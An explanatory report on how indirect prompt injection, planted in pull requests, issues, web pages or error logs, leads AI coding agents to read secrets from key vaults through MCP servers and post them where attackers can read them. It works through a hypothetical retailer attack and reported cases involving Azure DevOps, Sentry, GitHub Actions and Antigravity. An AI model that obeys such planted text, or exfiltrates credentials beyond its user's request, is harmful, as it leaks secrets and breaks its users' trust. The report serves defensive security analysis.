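# How prompt injection can leak secrets from cloud key vaults through Model Context Protocol servers

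## What are a key vault, an MCP server and a prompt injection?

A key vault is a cloud service that stores passwords and similar credentials and releases them only to users and programs with permission. Widely used examples are Azure Key Vault, AWS Secrets Manager and HashiCorp Vault. Companies now connect these services to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools. They often do this through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that uses this protocol to offer tools to an agent.

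Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, bug reports and emails, and an outsider can put instructions in that text. Security researchers call it a prompt injection when an agent follows those instructions. If the agent can both read a key vault and send messages, a prompt injection may cause it to send a secret outside the company without anyone breaking into the vault or any component malfunctioning.

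### What a vault stores, and why

A secret here is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, including a thief. Examples include a database password and an API key, which a program sends to a service to show that it may use it. Another is a connection string, which contains a database's address and often its password. Microsoft also lists shared access keys and the SSH keys used to log in to remote machines as secrets that belong in a vault.

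Programs need these values to run, and an easy way to supply them is to write them into the source code or a settings file next to it. Synopsys, a software company, says it has seen this failure "time after time", along with secrets stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In all these places, it is hard to control who reads a secret or to revoke it later. If a password is in the code, everyone with a copy of the code has it, including contractors who have left, and changing it means finding every copy.

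With a vault, the code holds only the secret's address. In an example from Microsoft's *About Azure Key Vault*, an application that needs a database fetches the connection string from the vault when it runs. The company can then replace the string in one place, decide who may fetch it and keep a log of who did. Once a permitted program has the string, though, keeping it secret depends on that program.

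### Secrets, keys and certificates

Azure Key Vault stores three types of object, and each object's web address includes its type, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault keys, secrets and certificates overview*. The vault responds differently to requests for each type, which determines how much an agent can leak.

When a caller requests a secret, the key vault returns the value itself. According to Microsoft, the service accepts up to 25 kilobytes of data, encrypts it without interpreting it, and later returns it to the caller as a string. The caller needs the actual value because, for example, a database that requires a password won't accept anything else.

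The cryptographic keys in an ordinary Azure vault come in pairs, with a public part that anyone may have and a private part that must stay hidden. A caller who asks for a key gets only the public part. To sign a document, the caller computes a short digest of it and sends the digest to the vault, which signs it with the private part and returns the signature. To decrypt data, the caller sends the encrypted data to the vault, which uses the private part to decrypt it and returns the readable data. Microsoft offers no export operation for keys, and a backup made by an administrator is useless outside the service. However, the vault can release a key to approved code inside a sealed hardware environment once that environment has proved what it is.

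If an injected instruction reaches an agent that has permission to use a key, the agent might sign or decrypt something it should not. But it cannot copy the private key out of the vault, so the misuse stops when an administrator withdraws the permission, whereas a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it.

A certificate ties a public key to a name, such as a website's address, so that a browser can check that it has reached the right machine. Azure Key Vault helps companies obtain, deploy and renew certificates. The certificate itself is public, since the website sends it to every visitor, but the matching private key is sensitive. Of the three types, secrets are the most exposed to a leak through an agent, because an ordinary, authorized read returns the usable value to the caller.

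### How a vault checks its callers

Each request passes two checks. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorization establishes which operations that caller may perform. In Azure, the caller signs in through Microsoft Entra ID, a directory of people and programs, and receives a token to present to the vault. For authorization, an administrator assigns the caller a role, such as one that allows reading secrets, under a scheme called role-based access control. The role can apply to one vault, a group of resources or a whole subscription, the unit in which a company rents Azure services. An older scheme of access policies, set separately for each vault, still exists, but Microsoft treats it as legacy. Together, an identity's roles and policies determine its reachable secrets, the secrets it is permitted to read.

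A program has to prove its identity to sign in to a key vault. If it does so with a password, the company still has a secret to store outside the vault. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault basic concepts* calls this the "first secret". The recommended solution is a managed identity, which the cloud platform gives to a running program or to the virtual machine it runs on. The platform renews the credentials automatically, and the code contains no password. The alternatives are a certificate or a stored secret for the program's own account. Microsoft advises against both where a managed identity is available, because someone has to keep replacing them.

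A program running on a developer's own computer usually signs in to the vault as the developer. Microsoft's sign-in library uses the session that the developer already has open in a code editor or command-line tool, so the program can reach the vault with the developer's permissions without asking for a password. A sign-in that any process in an environment can use this way is called an ambient credential. Ambient credentials are convenient, but they may give a tool installed for an agent far more access than anyone deliberately granted.

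Neither check tests why a request was made, so a request with a valid token and a permitted operation passes whether a person wanted the secret or a paragraph on a web page led to the call.

### The path of an ordinary tool call

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP as an open standard in November 2024 to replace the separate connectors that developers had been writing for every data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The maintainers call the revision of 28 July 2026 the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). It removes the opening handshake and the session, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

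The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) describes three parts. The MCP host is the application the user sees, such as a coding assistant, and it runs the model. Inside the host, a separate MCP client maintains the connection to each server. The MCP server provides tools and carries out calls to them. It may run on the user's machine, where it typically serves one client, or on a remote machine, where it typically serves many.

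A developer might ask a coding assistant to list all the secrets in a vault, which is one of Microsoft's sample requests for its Azure MCP Server. In this report, a vault server is an MCP server, like Azure's, whose tools read or manage a vault. The developer's request travels as follows.

1. Before the developer types anything, the host's client has asked the server for its tools. The server replies with a name for each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry and makes it available to the model.
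2. The developer's request goes to the model together with the tool descriptions and whatever else the conversation contains. All the text that the model receives at one time is its context.
3. The model produces a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here the name of the vault. The model runs nothing itself.
4. The host intercepts this text, may ask the developer to approve the call, and routes it through the client to the right server.
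5. The server signs in to Azure with the identity it has and sends the vault a normal request. The vault checks the identity's permissions and returns the names of the secrets.
6. The server packs the answer into a result, usually as plain text, and sends it back to the client.
7. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model then either writes a reply for the developer or asks for another call.

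The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model's output determines which tool runs and when. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it words this as a "should" and leaves the form of the interaction to the host, so the safeguard depends on the product.

The other feature is that the host sits between the model and the servers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, treats the host as the security boundary because the model never connects to a data source directly. That describes the connections correctly, but the arrangement protects less than it seems to. The host passes the model's requests to the servers and the servers' text back to the model, and that text shapes the model's next request.

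### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions or ignore a content rule. Because the attacker is the user, the attack normally reaches only what that user could already access.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will later read on someone else's behalf, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system and no contact with the victim. The instructions can be in a page that a search tool may retrieve, an email, or the documentation of a software package.

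Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists it among the threats to that product but describes it as a failure to validate user input, which lets an attacker pass malicious instructions to the server for execution. This is closer to older attacks in which hostile input reaches a command interpreter. The page excludes the underlying model's inherent vulnerabilities from the product's threat model. Careful validation at the server would do little against an indirect injection, because the resulting call can be well formed, with a valid tool name, a valid vault and a permitted operation.

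Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate indirect injection against real applications, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications of their own with tools for search, email and memory. For Bing Chat, they used a browser sidebar that let the model read the user's open page, and they hid instructions in that page where the user could not see them. In one test, they planted text giving the chatbot the goal of obtaining the user's real name and passing it on through a link. The chatbot worked towards this over several turns, using persuasion that nobody had scripted. They also noticed that prompts Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they were inside a web page.

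The results with Copilot were weaker. Instructions in a code comment could influence its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and shrank considerably in larger programs. The paper shows that the attack is possible and explains how it works, but it reports no success rates, and its mock applications used prepared content without accessing a live system. Only later measurements can show how often the attack succeeds against current models.

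The mechanism, which has outlasted the products, comes from the way a language model takes its input. The host joins the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results into one sequence of text, and the model continues the whole sequence. Hosts add markers to show where each part comes from, and training makes models give more weight to some parts than to others, but the markers are part of the same sequence and the weighting is only a learned tendency. Language models lack the separation found in a well-written program that queries a database, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database will not execute the input, whatever it contains. Greshake and colleagues write that data and instructions "are not disentangled", and Gaire and colleagues find the same in many MCP implementations, where context,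 metadata and executable instructions are not strongly isolated from one another.

Useful agents have to act on the text in tool results, so telling a model to ignore all of it would not be a good fix. The MCP specification recommends that hosts pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its mistake. In the specification's example, a flight search fails because the departure date is in the past, and the error message says the date must be in the future. The model is supposed to read this and try again with another date. Here, text from outside is meant to change the agent's next action, and an instruction planted in a bug report reaches the model by the same route.

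The route is also the same for every server. If a developer connects a coding assistant to both a vault server and a tool that reads public bug reports, the host offers the model both sets of tools from one registry. A stranger's bug report and a password from the vault can then end up in the same context.

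## What does a vault server return to the model?

Some of a vault server's tools return only names, dates and settings. Others return a working password, which the host adds to the model's context like any other tool result. Microsoft and HashiCorp publish lists of their tools that show fairly clearly which ones return passwords.

### The Key Vault tools in Microsoft's server

Microsoft documents eleven Key Vault tools in the Azure MCP Server. The tool that reads a secret takes a vault name and a secret name and returns the secret's value. One of Microsoft's sample requests for this tool asks for the value of a certificate's password. The tool that lists secrets takes only the vault name and returns a list of the secrets without their values. The list still helps an attacker because it supplies the names that the reading tool requires, and a name like "database-connection-string" shows which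 secret is worth reading.

The tools for keys and certificates return properties, such as a certificate's expiry date. Another tool returns the settings of a managed HSM, a type of vault built on dedicated security hardware.

Plaintext can also enter the model's context on its way to the vault. To create a secret, the model has to supply its value. To import a certificate, it supplies either the certificate data, which includes the private key, or the path of a file that contains it, along with the file's password if it has one. Giving a path can keep the private key out of the context, but any password would still be in it.

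| Operation | Does plaintext pass through the context? | "Read Only" label | "Secret" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| List secrets | No | Yes | No |
| Read a secret | Yes, in the result | Yes | Yes |
| Create a secret | Yes, in the input | No | Yes |
| Read or list keys | No | Yes | No |
| Create a key | No | No | No |
| Read or list certificates | No | Yes | No |
| Create a certificate | No | No | No |
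| Import a certificate | Sometimes, in the input | No | No |
| Read managed HSM settings | No | Yes | No |

### Why one tool is both "Secret" and "Read Only"

The two labels in the table are among six that Microsoft attaches to every tool as hints about its behaviour, and both fit a call that reads a password. Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?* defines "Read Only" to mean that a call changes nothing in its environment, and "Secret" to mean that the response may contain credentials, which should be sanitized before they reach the model or a log.

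Reading from a vault can do damage even when nothing is changed, so the common practice of treating read-only tools as safe, though sensible for many systems, is risky here. The Azure server has a start option that blocks all write operations, which an administrator might turn on as a precaution. Microsoft classes fetching a secret as a read, so that tool should remain available. The option would stop the agent from writing the secret to Azure storage, but it has no effect on the tools of other servers connected to the same host.

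The "Secret" label doesn't remove anything from a response. It is Microsoft's own addition to the protocol's labels, so another company's host may ignore it. A host that strictly followed the advice would have to remove the value the user asked for. Microsoft also requires the user's consent before such a read, but consent doesn't control where the value goes afterwards.

Microsoft doesn't apply the "Open World" label to any of the Key Vault tools. The label marks tools that deal with unpredictable outside parties, such as web search, so each Key Vault tool is correctly labeled on its own. But a leak usually combines a tool that reads the secret with another that sends it somewhere, and labels on individual tools can't show that combination.

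In a later version of its tool reference, Microsoft merges reading and listing into one tool. The tool returns a secret's value if the model supplies the secret's name, and otherwise lists the vault's secrets. The "Secret" label applies only when the model requests a specific secret. The server has a start option that exposes only chosen tools. With separate tools, an administrator could use it to allow listing without reading. The merged tool makes this harder because the two operations differ only by an optional input.

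### Requests that carry a secret to another service

Most people who connect an agent to a vault probably want it to finish a job that needs a password, rather than to show them the password. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts* includes a sample request to get a connection string from a vault, connect to the database and list its collections. In a longer example, the agent fetches credentials from Key Vault, uses them to connect to Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, queries the data and stores the results in Azure Storage.

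Another sample request asks the agent to create a storage container and "upload the contents of my key vault secret to a blob" (a blob is a file in Azure Storage). In ordinary MCP calls, the vault tool doesn't send the secret directly to the storage tool. It returns the secret to the model, which writes it into the input of the next call. Anyone with read access to the container can then open this copy of the secret, even without permission to read the vault. An attacker could use the same two calls to copy a secret into a container they can read.

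These workflows are appealing because an agent does jobs that an administrator would otherwise do by clicking through a web portal or writing a script. Replacing a storage credential means generating a new connection string, updating the secret in the vault and restarting the application that uses it. Microsoft presents these steps as a single request. When a company deploys a new service, an agent can also fetch the storage account's connection string and save it in the vault.

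Microsoft gives inconsistent advice about rotating secrets through the MCP server. In its overview of the Key Vault tools, Microsoft recommends the server for quick queries and inventory checks, and its command-line tools for sensitive operations "like secret rotation". Yet the concepts guide includes rotation among its common patterns.

Some of the jobs don't require the model to see a secret. Finding the secrets that expire in the next 30 days, another of Microsoft's examples, takes only metadata. According to Microsoft, the Azure server connects to other Azure services by default through the user's own sign-in or a managed identity, but it can also use access keys or connection strings. An agent may therefore be able to query an Azure database without first fetching its password. It would still need the key for a service outside Azure that accepts only an API key.

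### HashiCorp's server and its threat model

HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists what each tool in the Vault MCP server returns. The tool that reads a secret returns "The secret value". Listing secrets returns the paths where they are stored, and creating or deleting a secret returns a confirmation. Other tools create and delete whole mounts, the storage areas in which Vault keeps secrets. Microsoft's eleven Key Vault tools include none for deletion.

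HashiCorp lists the output of a tool that issues certificates as "The issued certificate details", but doesn't specify in that entry whether these include the private key. If they do, this tool also puts a usable credential in the model's context.

HashiCorp tells users that they don't have to call the tools themselves, because the tools work automatically when a user asks a relevant question. Its example for the secrets tools is a question about how to store and access an API key securely. A user might ask that to get general advice, without expecting the agent to open the vault. Whether the agent opens it depends on how the model interprets the question.

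HashiCorp's threat model for the server covers several dangers besides prompt injection. One is hallucination, where a model produces false information and a user applies it without checking. Another is tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description. In a rug pull, the operator of a remote server changes its tools after the user has approved them. In tool shadowing, a malicious server connected to the same host overrides a trusted server's tools.

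HashiCorp has a fair reason to exclude the weaknesses of its customers' models from its threat model, since it doesn't make those models. But the exclusion matters more for a server that returns passwords than for one that returns weather forecasts. Even when the reading tool works as designed, it can give a valid password to a model that later follows a planted instruction. HashiCorp's threat model doesn't cover the weakness that causes this harm, although its own tool supplied the password. The company that connects the server to a model has to assess that risk itself.

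### What AWS and Google document

AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that agents with access to a command line or AWS's programming interfaces can request a secret and receive it as plaintext in their context. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced an add-on that steers coding agents away from such requests. AWS said that until then, developers using these agents could retrieve plaintext secrets "without any guardrails".

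An agent without the add-on can probably get secret values from an official AWS MCP server. AWS lists read requests made through MCP tools among the routes to a secret that the add-on blocks. The add-on's helper program can also use the developer's credentials to get a secret's value from AWS's own MCP endpoint, so the endpoint can return secret values to an authorized caller. AWS calls the add-on a best-effort defence, "not a security boundary".

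Google's documentation doesn't settle whether an MCP server can return a secret's value from Google Secret Manager to the model. Google Cloud's *Supported products* lists dozens of official remote MCP servers, including a preview server for the Google Cloud command-line tool but none for Secret Manager. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the command-line server can run commands that create, change or delete resources. The forbidden commands it names include those for signing in and for billing, but not those for secrets. Commands run with the caller's permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server*. If the server accepts a command that prints a secret, a caller with permission to read that secret would presumably get the value.

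Google's server for Cloud SQL, its database service, is another possible route for leaks. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud SQL remote MCP server* lists access to a secret in Secret Manager among the permissions the server requires. This suggests the server uses secrets in some of its work, but it could do so without returning them to the model. A test with a dummy secret would show whether each server returns secrets to the model.

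### Where the copies go

A secret that a vault server returns passes through the server's memory into the host's copy of the conversation. If the model runs on another company's machines, as it does for most commercial assistants, the host sends the conversation there and resends it at every later step. Reading a secret once can therefore put it into many requests to the model provider.

Other copies may last longer than the task. Many hosts save the conversation so the user can return to it. A host, server or monitoring tool may also write tool results to a log. The Azure server has a debug option, off by default, that produces more detailed logs. AWS says a value can leak through conversation history, logs and later tool calls. The number of copies and how long they last depend on the products and their settings.

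The vault's log records that a secret was read, but not where it was copied afterwards. To remove every trace of a secret that has entered an agent's context, a company would have to search the developer's machine, its own logging systems and perhaps the model provider's storage. Replacing the secret is usually more practical, because it makes all the copies useless at once.

### Exposure before an attack

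Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a credential leak from an agent system as a chain of five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product that keeps credentials away from agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The chain organizes the risk but doesn't measure how often leaks happen.

The chain begins with introduction, when a reusable secret enters the system through a user's message, a source file, a tool definition or an MCP server's configuration. During propagation, the system copies the secret into the model's context, conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. The trigger is an event that leads to disclosure or misuse. During execution, someone uses the credential to read, change or delete data, or to reach other systems. Persistence means that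 a long-lived credential keeps working outside the original session and beyond the company's controls.

No attacker is needed before the trigger, and the trigger itself may not need one, because Kenney and colleagues count ordinary model error as a possible trigger alongside prompt injection. By then, the secret may already be in half a dozen places that weren't designed to hold secrets, and an intruder who breaks into one of them can take it without injecting any instructions. Kenney and colleagues cite a related case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets stored for its users' applications. The case is only a partial parallel to copies in logs and chat histories, because the secrets were in a store meant for them and the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every one.

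The evidence on persistence comes mainly from public code. Kenney and colleagues report that the security company GitGuardian found about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, though they point out that detecting a secret doesn't prove it still worked. They also cite earlier academic research that found many secrets in public repositories remained valid long after they were published. This suggests that companies are often slow to replace exposed credentials, but we can't infer from it how many secrets are in agents' histories.

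Vault servers change the chain because a tool result can introduce the secret, and the model's output determines when the tool is called. The examples of introduction that Kenney and colleagues give are mostly secrets that a person has pasted, coded or configured. If a developer asked for a database password earlier in the session, a planted instruction only has to get the agent to send it. If nobody has asked for one, the instruction can also make the agent read one from the vault, so the trigger comes before the introduction.

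## How does a planted instruction lead to a leaked secret?

A secret leaks from a vault through an agent in four steps. First, an attacker's text enters the agent's context. Second, the model acts on that text by requesting a tool call. Third, the vault server returns a secret into the same context. Fourth, the agent sends the secret out through an exit channel, which is any action that can send data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as posting a public comment.

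In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that an attacker can steal data through an agent that meets three conditions. The agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data to the outside.

Each condition makes one of the steps possible. Untrusted content lets the planted text in, access to the vault supplies the secret, and a way out lets the secret reach the attacker. The remaining step, in which the model acts on the text, has no condition of its own because a company can't remove a model's tendency to follow instructions the way it can disconnect a tool. Willison accepts that a developer can make this step less likely, for example by telling the model not to obey such text. He doubts that such measures will work every time, since a model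 can respond differently to the same input and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions together.

It is hard to keep a coding assistant from meeting all three conditions. It reads bug reports and proposed changes from other people, and it posts comments, so it often meets two of them before anyone connects a vault. A single server can also meet all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports, read private code and publish what it found in the private code.

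### A retailer's coding agent

Suppose a retailer keeps 40 secrets in one key vault, including the connection string for the live customer database, the key for the payment provider and the passwords of several internal systems. The retailer's developers use a coding agent to review pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague checks before the company adopts them. The agent also tests each change, and for this it needs two of the secrets: the password of a test database and the key to the payment provider's test system.

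A senior developer is responsible for the reviews. Her MCP host connects to a server for the code-hosting service and to a vault server, and both use her sign-in. Because she sometimes repairs live systems, she has permission to read all 40 secrets. The attacker is a contractor who can propose changes to the shop's website and read the comments on them, but has no access to the vault.

### Planted text enters the context

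The contractor opens a pull request that fixes a real fault in the calculation of shipping costs. He includes instructions for an agent in its description, in a form that the website doesn't display. The code-hosting service accepts the pull request because he has permission to open one in this project. The senior developer reads the description and believes she has seen all of it. When she asks her agent to review the change, the code server fetches the full description with her credentials, and the host adds it to the model's context.

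Attackers can plant instructions in many places besides pull requests, and their choice depends largely on who can write to each. Only people with the right access can open a pull request in a private project, but in many public projects anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or change request).

An attacker can plant instructions on a web page without access to the victim's systems, but the agent has to visit the page. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. PromptArmor hid its instructions in tiny type on a page that looked like a developer's guide to connecting two products.

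Outsiders can sometimes write to a company's error logs, even though the logs look like the company's own data. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications, must accept reports from the browsers of visitors to its customers' websites. It therefore gives each customer an identifier that can be used to submit reports but not read them, and customers include it in the public code of their pages. The security company Tenet Security used this identifier to send false error reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. When a developer asked an agent to fix open errors, Sentry's MCP server returned Tenet's text, formatted like Sentry's own advice. The agent then ran the code in that text with the developer's full privileges.

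Tenet says it found at least 2,388 organizations with usable identifiers exposed and confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. The company specializes in securing AI agents, so it benefits if customers consider the problem serious.

Microsoft (2025) also counts tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains the planted text, as indirect prompt injection. The attacker has to control or alter a server that the victim connects to, which is usually harder than filing a bug report. But the planted text can then reach the model in every session that uses the server, whatever the user asks for.

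### The model acts on the text

The retailer's model now has the developer's request, the proposed code and the contractor's instructions in one sequence of text. If the attack works, the model's next output is a request to list the secrets in the vault. The host checks that the tool exists and the inputs have the right form, and the request passes both checks. If the host runs tools without asking the user, the call goes ahead while the developer believes the agent is reading code.

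The attack can fail at this step because the model may ignore the contractor's text or warn the developer about it. The same text may also work on one run and fail on the next. If nobody notices a failed attempt, the contractor can try again with another pull request the next day.

In Tenet's tests, 85% of attempts succeeded across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the planted code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. But Tenet's text looked like a solution to the problem the developer had just asked about. The contractor might succeed less often, because opening a vault has less to do with a review of shipping costs. However, the retailer's agent already fetches test passwords from the vault during ordinary reviews, which makes another vault request look less out of place.

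### The vault server releases a secret

The vault server signs in as the senior developer and passes on the request. The vault confirms that the sign-in is valid and that her role allows her to list secrets, so it returns 40 names. The model selects the connection string for the live customer database, and a second call returns its value. Both calls succeed because the developer has these permissions. The administrator who assigned her role expected her to decide when to use it.

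The review needed two secrets, so the other 38 were exposed unnecessarily. If the agent's identity could read only those two, the contractor could still steal them, but they would give him access to a test database and a practice payment system instead of customer records.

If the agent had already fetched the two test secrets when it read the planted text, the contractor could instruct it to send those instead. The vault's log would then show only the reads that an ordinary review produces.

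### An exit channel carries the secret out

The connection string is now in the model's context, where the contractor can't see it, so he also instructed the agent to post it as a comment on his pull request. The code-hosting service allows the comment because the developer has permission to comment there. She believes the agent is posting its review. The contractor opens his pull request and reads the string. He may still be unable to use it if the database accepts connections only from the retailer's own network.

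Other exit channels also depend on what the attacker can read. Writing a secret to cloud storage leaks it if the storage is public or the attacker has access to it. Posting the secret in a chat channel leaks it if the attacker is a member. Email can both deliver the planted instruction and carry the secret out. In an example from Willison, an attacker emails instructions to a user's assistant, which then forwards the user's password-reset messages to the attacker.

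Web requests are harder to control because a tool can leak data through them even if it has no function for sending messages. The address in a request can contain the data, and whoever runs the site at that address receives it. Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click is enough. In the Antigravity demonstration, the agent collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

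By June 2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products in which people had found attacks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the exit channel. This works best when one company controls the whole product. MCP users combine servers from different suppliers, so the supplier of a vault server can't know which exit channels the other servers will provide. The retailer also can't simply block comments, because its agent uses them to deliver its reviews.

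### The flaw in Microsoft's Azure DevOps server

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed a real attack that closely resembles the retailer's. The attack affects Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service companies use to store code, plan work and run pipelines (automated jobs that build and test software). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) covers Manifold's findings, Microsoft's reply and the outlet's own check of the source code.

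In Manifold's scenario, the attacker could contribute to one project but had no access to a second. The reviewer could access both, and the MCP server acted with the reviewer's permissions. Manifold considers this normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check.

The attacker hid instructions in the description of a pull request, in a type of comment that Azure DevOps doesn't display on its web page. Its programming interface still returns such comments, and the MCP server passed the text to the agent. When the reviewer asked for a review, the agent did three things the reviewer hadn't asked for:

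1. It started a pipeline in the second project.
2. It read a confidential wiki page that the attacker couldn't open.
3. It posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it.

The reviewer had permission for all these calls. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and Claude Code, so the attack doesn't depend on one company's agent.

Microsoft had already protected the server's tools that return wiki pages and build logs with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. The tool that returns a pull request didn't have this protection. A company that installs the server would have trouble noticing this, because the tool works normally without spotlighting.

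Manifold ran its test with automatic approval, so the agent never asked before using a tool. A reviewer who had to approve each call might have wondered why a code review needed a pipeline in another project. The attack also required a workflow that gives outsiders' text to an agent, and a reviewer with more access than the attacker. Many companies probably meet both requirements. Manifold adds that teams are moving towards reviews that start automatically, where nobody may be watching when the agent reads the planted text.

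Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk". It didn't say whether it would change the code or request a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. It noted that an attacker must already have write access to a project and that a second person must use an AI tool on the content. The access requirement excludes complete outsiders, but contractors and junior staff often have write access, and asking an agent to review a pull request is an ordinary use of the product. Microsoft also advised customers to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, which offers little protection against text that the web page doesn't display.

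As of 21 July 2026, Microsoft hadn't released a fix. The Hacker News found the gap still present in the current source code that day and found no CVE number for it. Manifold had tested version 2.7.0, and the latest release was version 2.8.0, from 24 June. No public report described anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests. On 22 July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft had acknowledged and triaged the issue.

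The code may have changed since then. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (August 2026) reports that Microsoft had recently consolidated the tools in the local server, which runs on a user's own machine. The article doesn't mention the flaw, and the consolidation alone doesn't show whether Microsoft fixed it.

Microsoft also made a second version, which it hosts itself, generally available in August. Manifold had tested only the local server, but it told The Hacker News that the cause was the server's code, not how clients connect to it. If so, the hosted version could have the same flaw. Claude Code and Cursor couldn't connect to the hosted version at release, so developers using those agents had to stay with the local one.

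Farhan Shahnewaz, a Microsoft engineer quoted by InfoQ, presents it as a strength of the hosted server that an assistant gets exactly the developer's permissions. This stops the agent from exceeding its user's access, but it wouldn't have prevented Manifold's attack, which needed only the reviewer's access.

Manifold says that an agent in this position can also reach source code and secrets, but its demonstration leaked only the wiki page. An agent connected to a vault server could, in principle, call the tool that reads secrets instead of the one that reads wiki pages. However, Microsoft's vault tool requires the user's consent before it returns a secret. Manifold's test had no consent prompts, so it doesn't show that the attack would work against a vault that has them.

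### Attacks that have leaked credentials

Security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University also used planted text to steal credentials from three agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code project. They planted instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. The agents returned the credentials in comments or code changes, so the attackers needed no server of their own. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes the results.

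Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review posted an Anthropic API key and a GitHub access token in a comment, listed as review findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key publicly. GitHub's Copilot Agent exposed four credentials despite a filter that hid sensitive values from its commands, a secret scanner and a network firewall. The agent sent out the credentials in an ordinary code upload, which it had permission to make. A firewall that blocks unknown websites therefore might not stop a leak through the retailer's own code-hosting service.

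The attacks also differed in how much the victim had to do. On GitHub Actions, opening a pull request can be enough to start an agent, without anyone asking for a review. The attack on Copilot required a person to assign the issue to the agent, but that person couldn't see the planted text on the page.

The vendors disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent as critical, at 9.4 out of 10. Google paid a $1,337 reward. GitHub first called the problem a known limitation of its architecture, then reopened the report and paid $500. If a vendor treats such a flaw as a known limitation, customers may not get a security notice or a corrected version.

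Guan's attacks took credentials from the environments in which the agents ran, and the Antigravity demonstration took them from a developer's workspace. Tenet's attack ran code on developers' machines, which is another way to steal credentials. None of these attacks used an MCP server to read a secret from a cloud vault. They are only some of the public cases, though, and someone may have demonstrated such a leak or carried one out.

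The attacks show that planted text can make an agent read data that the text's author can't access, and that an agent can post a working credential where an attacker can read it. The vendors' documentation shows that vault servers can return secrets to a model. To leak a vault secret this way, an attacker would need all three things to happen in one session, the model to follow the planted instructions through several calls, and no one to stop it.

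## Which privilege boundaries fail?

The vault, the code-hosting service and the MCP host all worked correctly in the retailer's leak, each allowing requests that met its rules. The rules didn't help because of what each system was built to stop.

### What an access check takes into account

We can write a vault's access check as a function with three inputs:

**allow(identity, action, resource)**

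An access check takes the caller, the action and the object, and returns yes or no. For the retailer, allow(senior developer, read, live connection string) returns yes, because she sometimes repairs live systems. The contractor's planted text leads to a call with the same three inputs, so it gets the same answer. Some companies also check other conditions, such as the network the call comes from, but this call comes from the developer's own computer and would probably meet those too.

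The vault's access check doesn't include the origin of the instruction. Adding it would be hard because the model's output doesn't reliably show which text led to the call, so the host has no dependable origin to pass to the vault.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in a system with several agents. A user asks one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and a message in the inbox contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It can authenticate the caller but can't detect that a stranger's message caused the call.

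### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the file that held Tymshare's billing records, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

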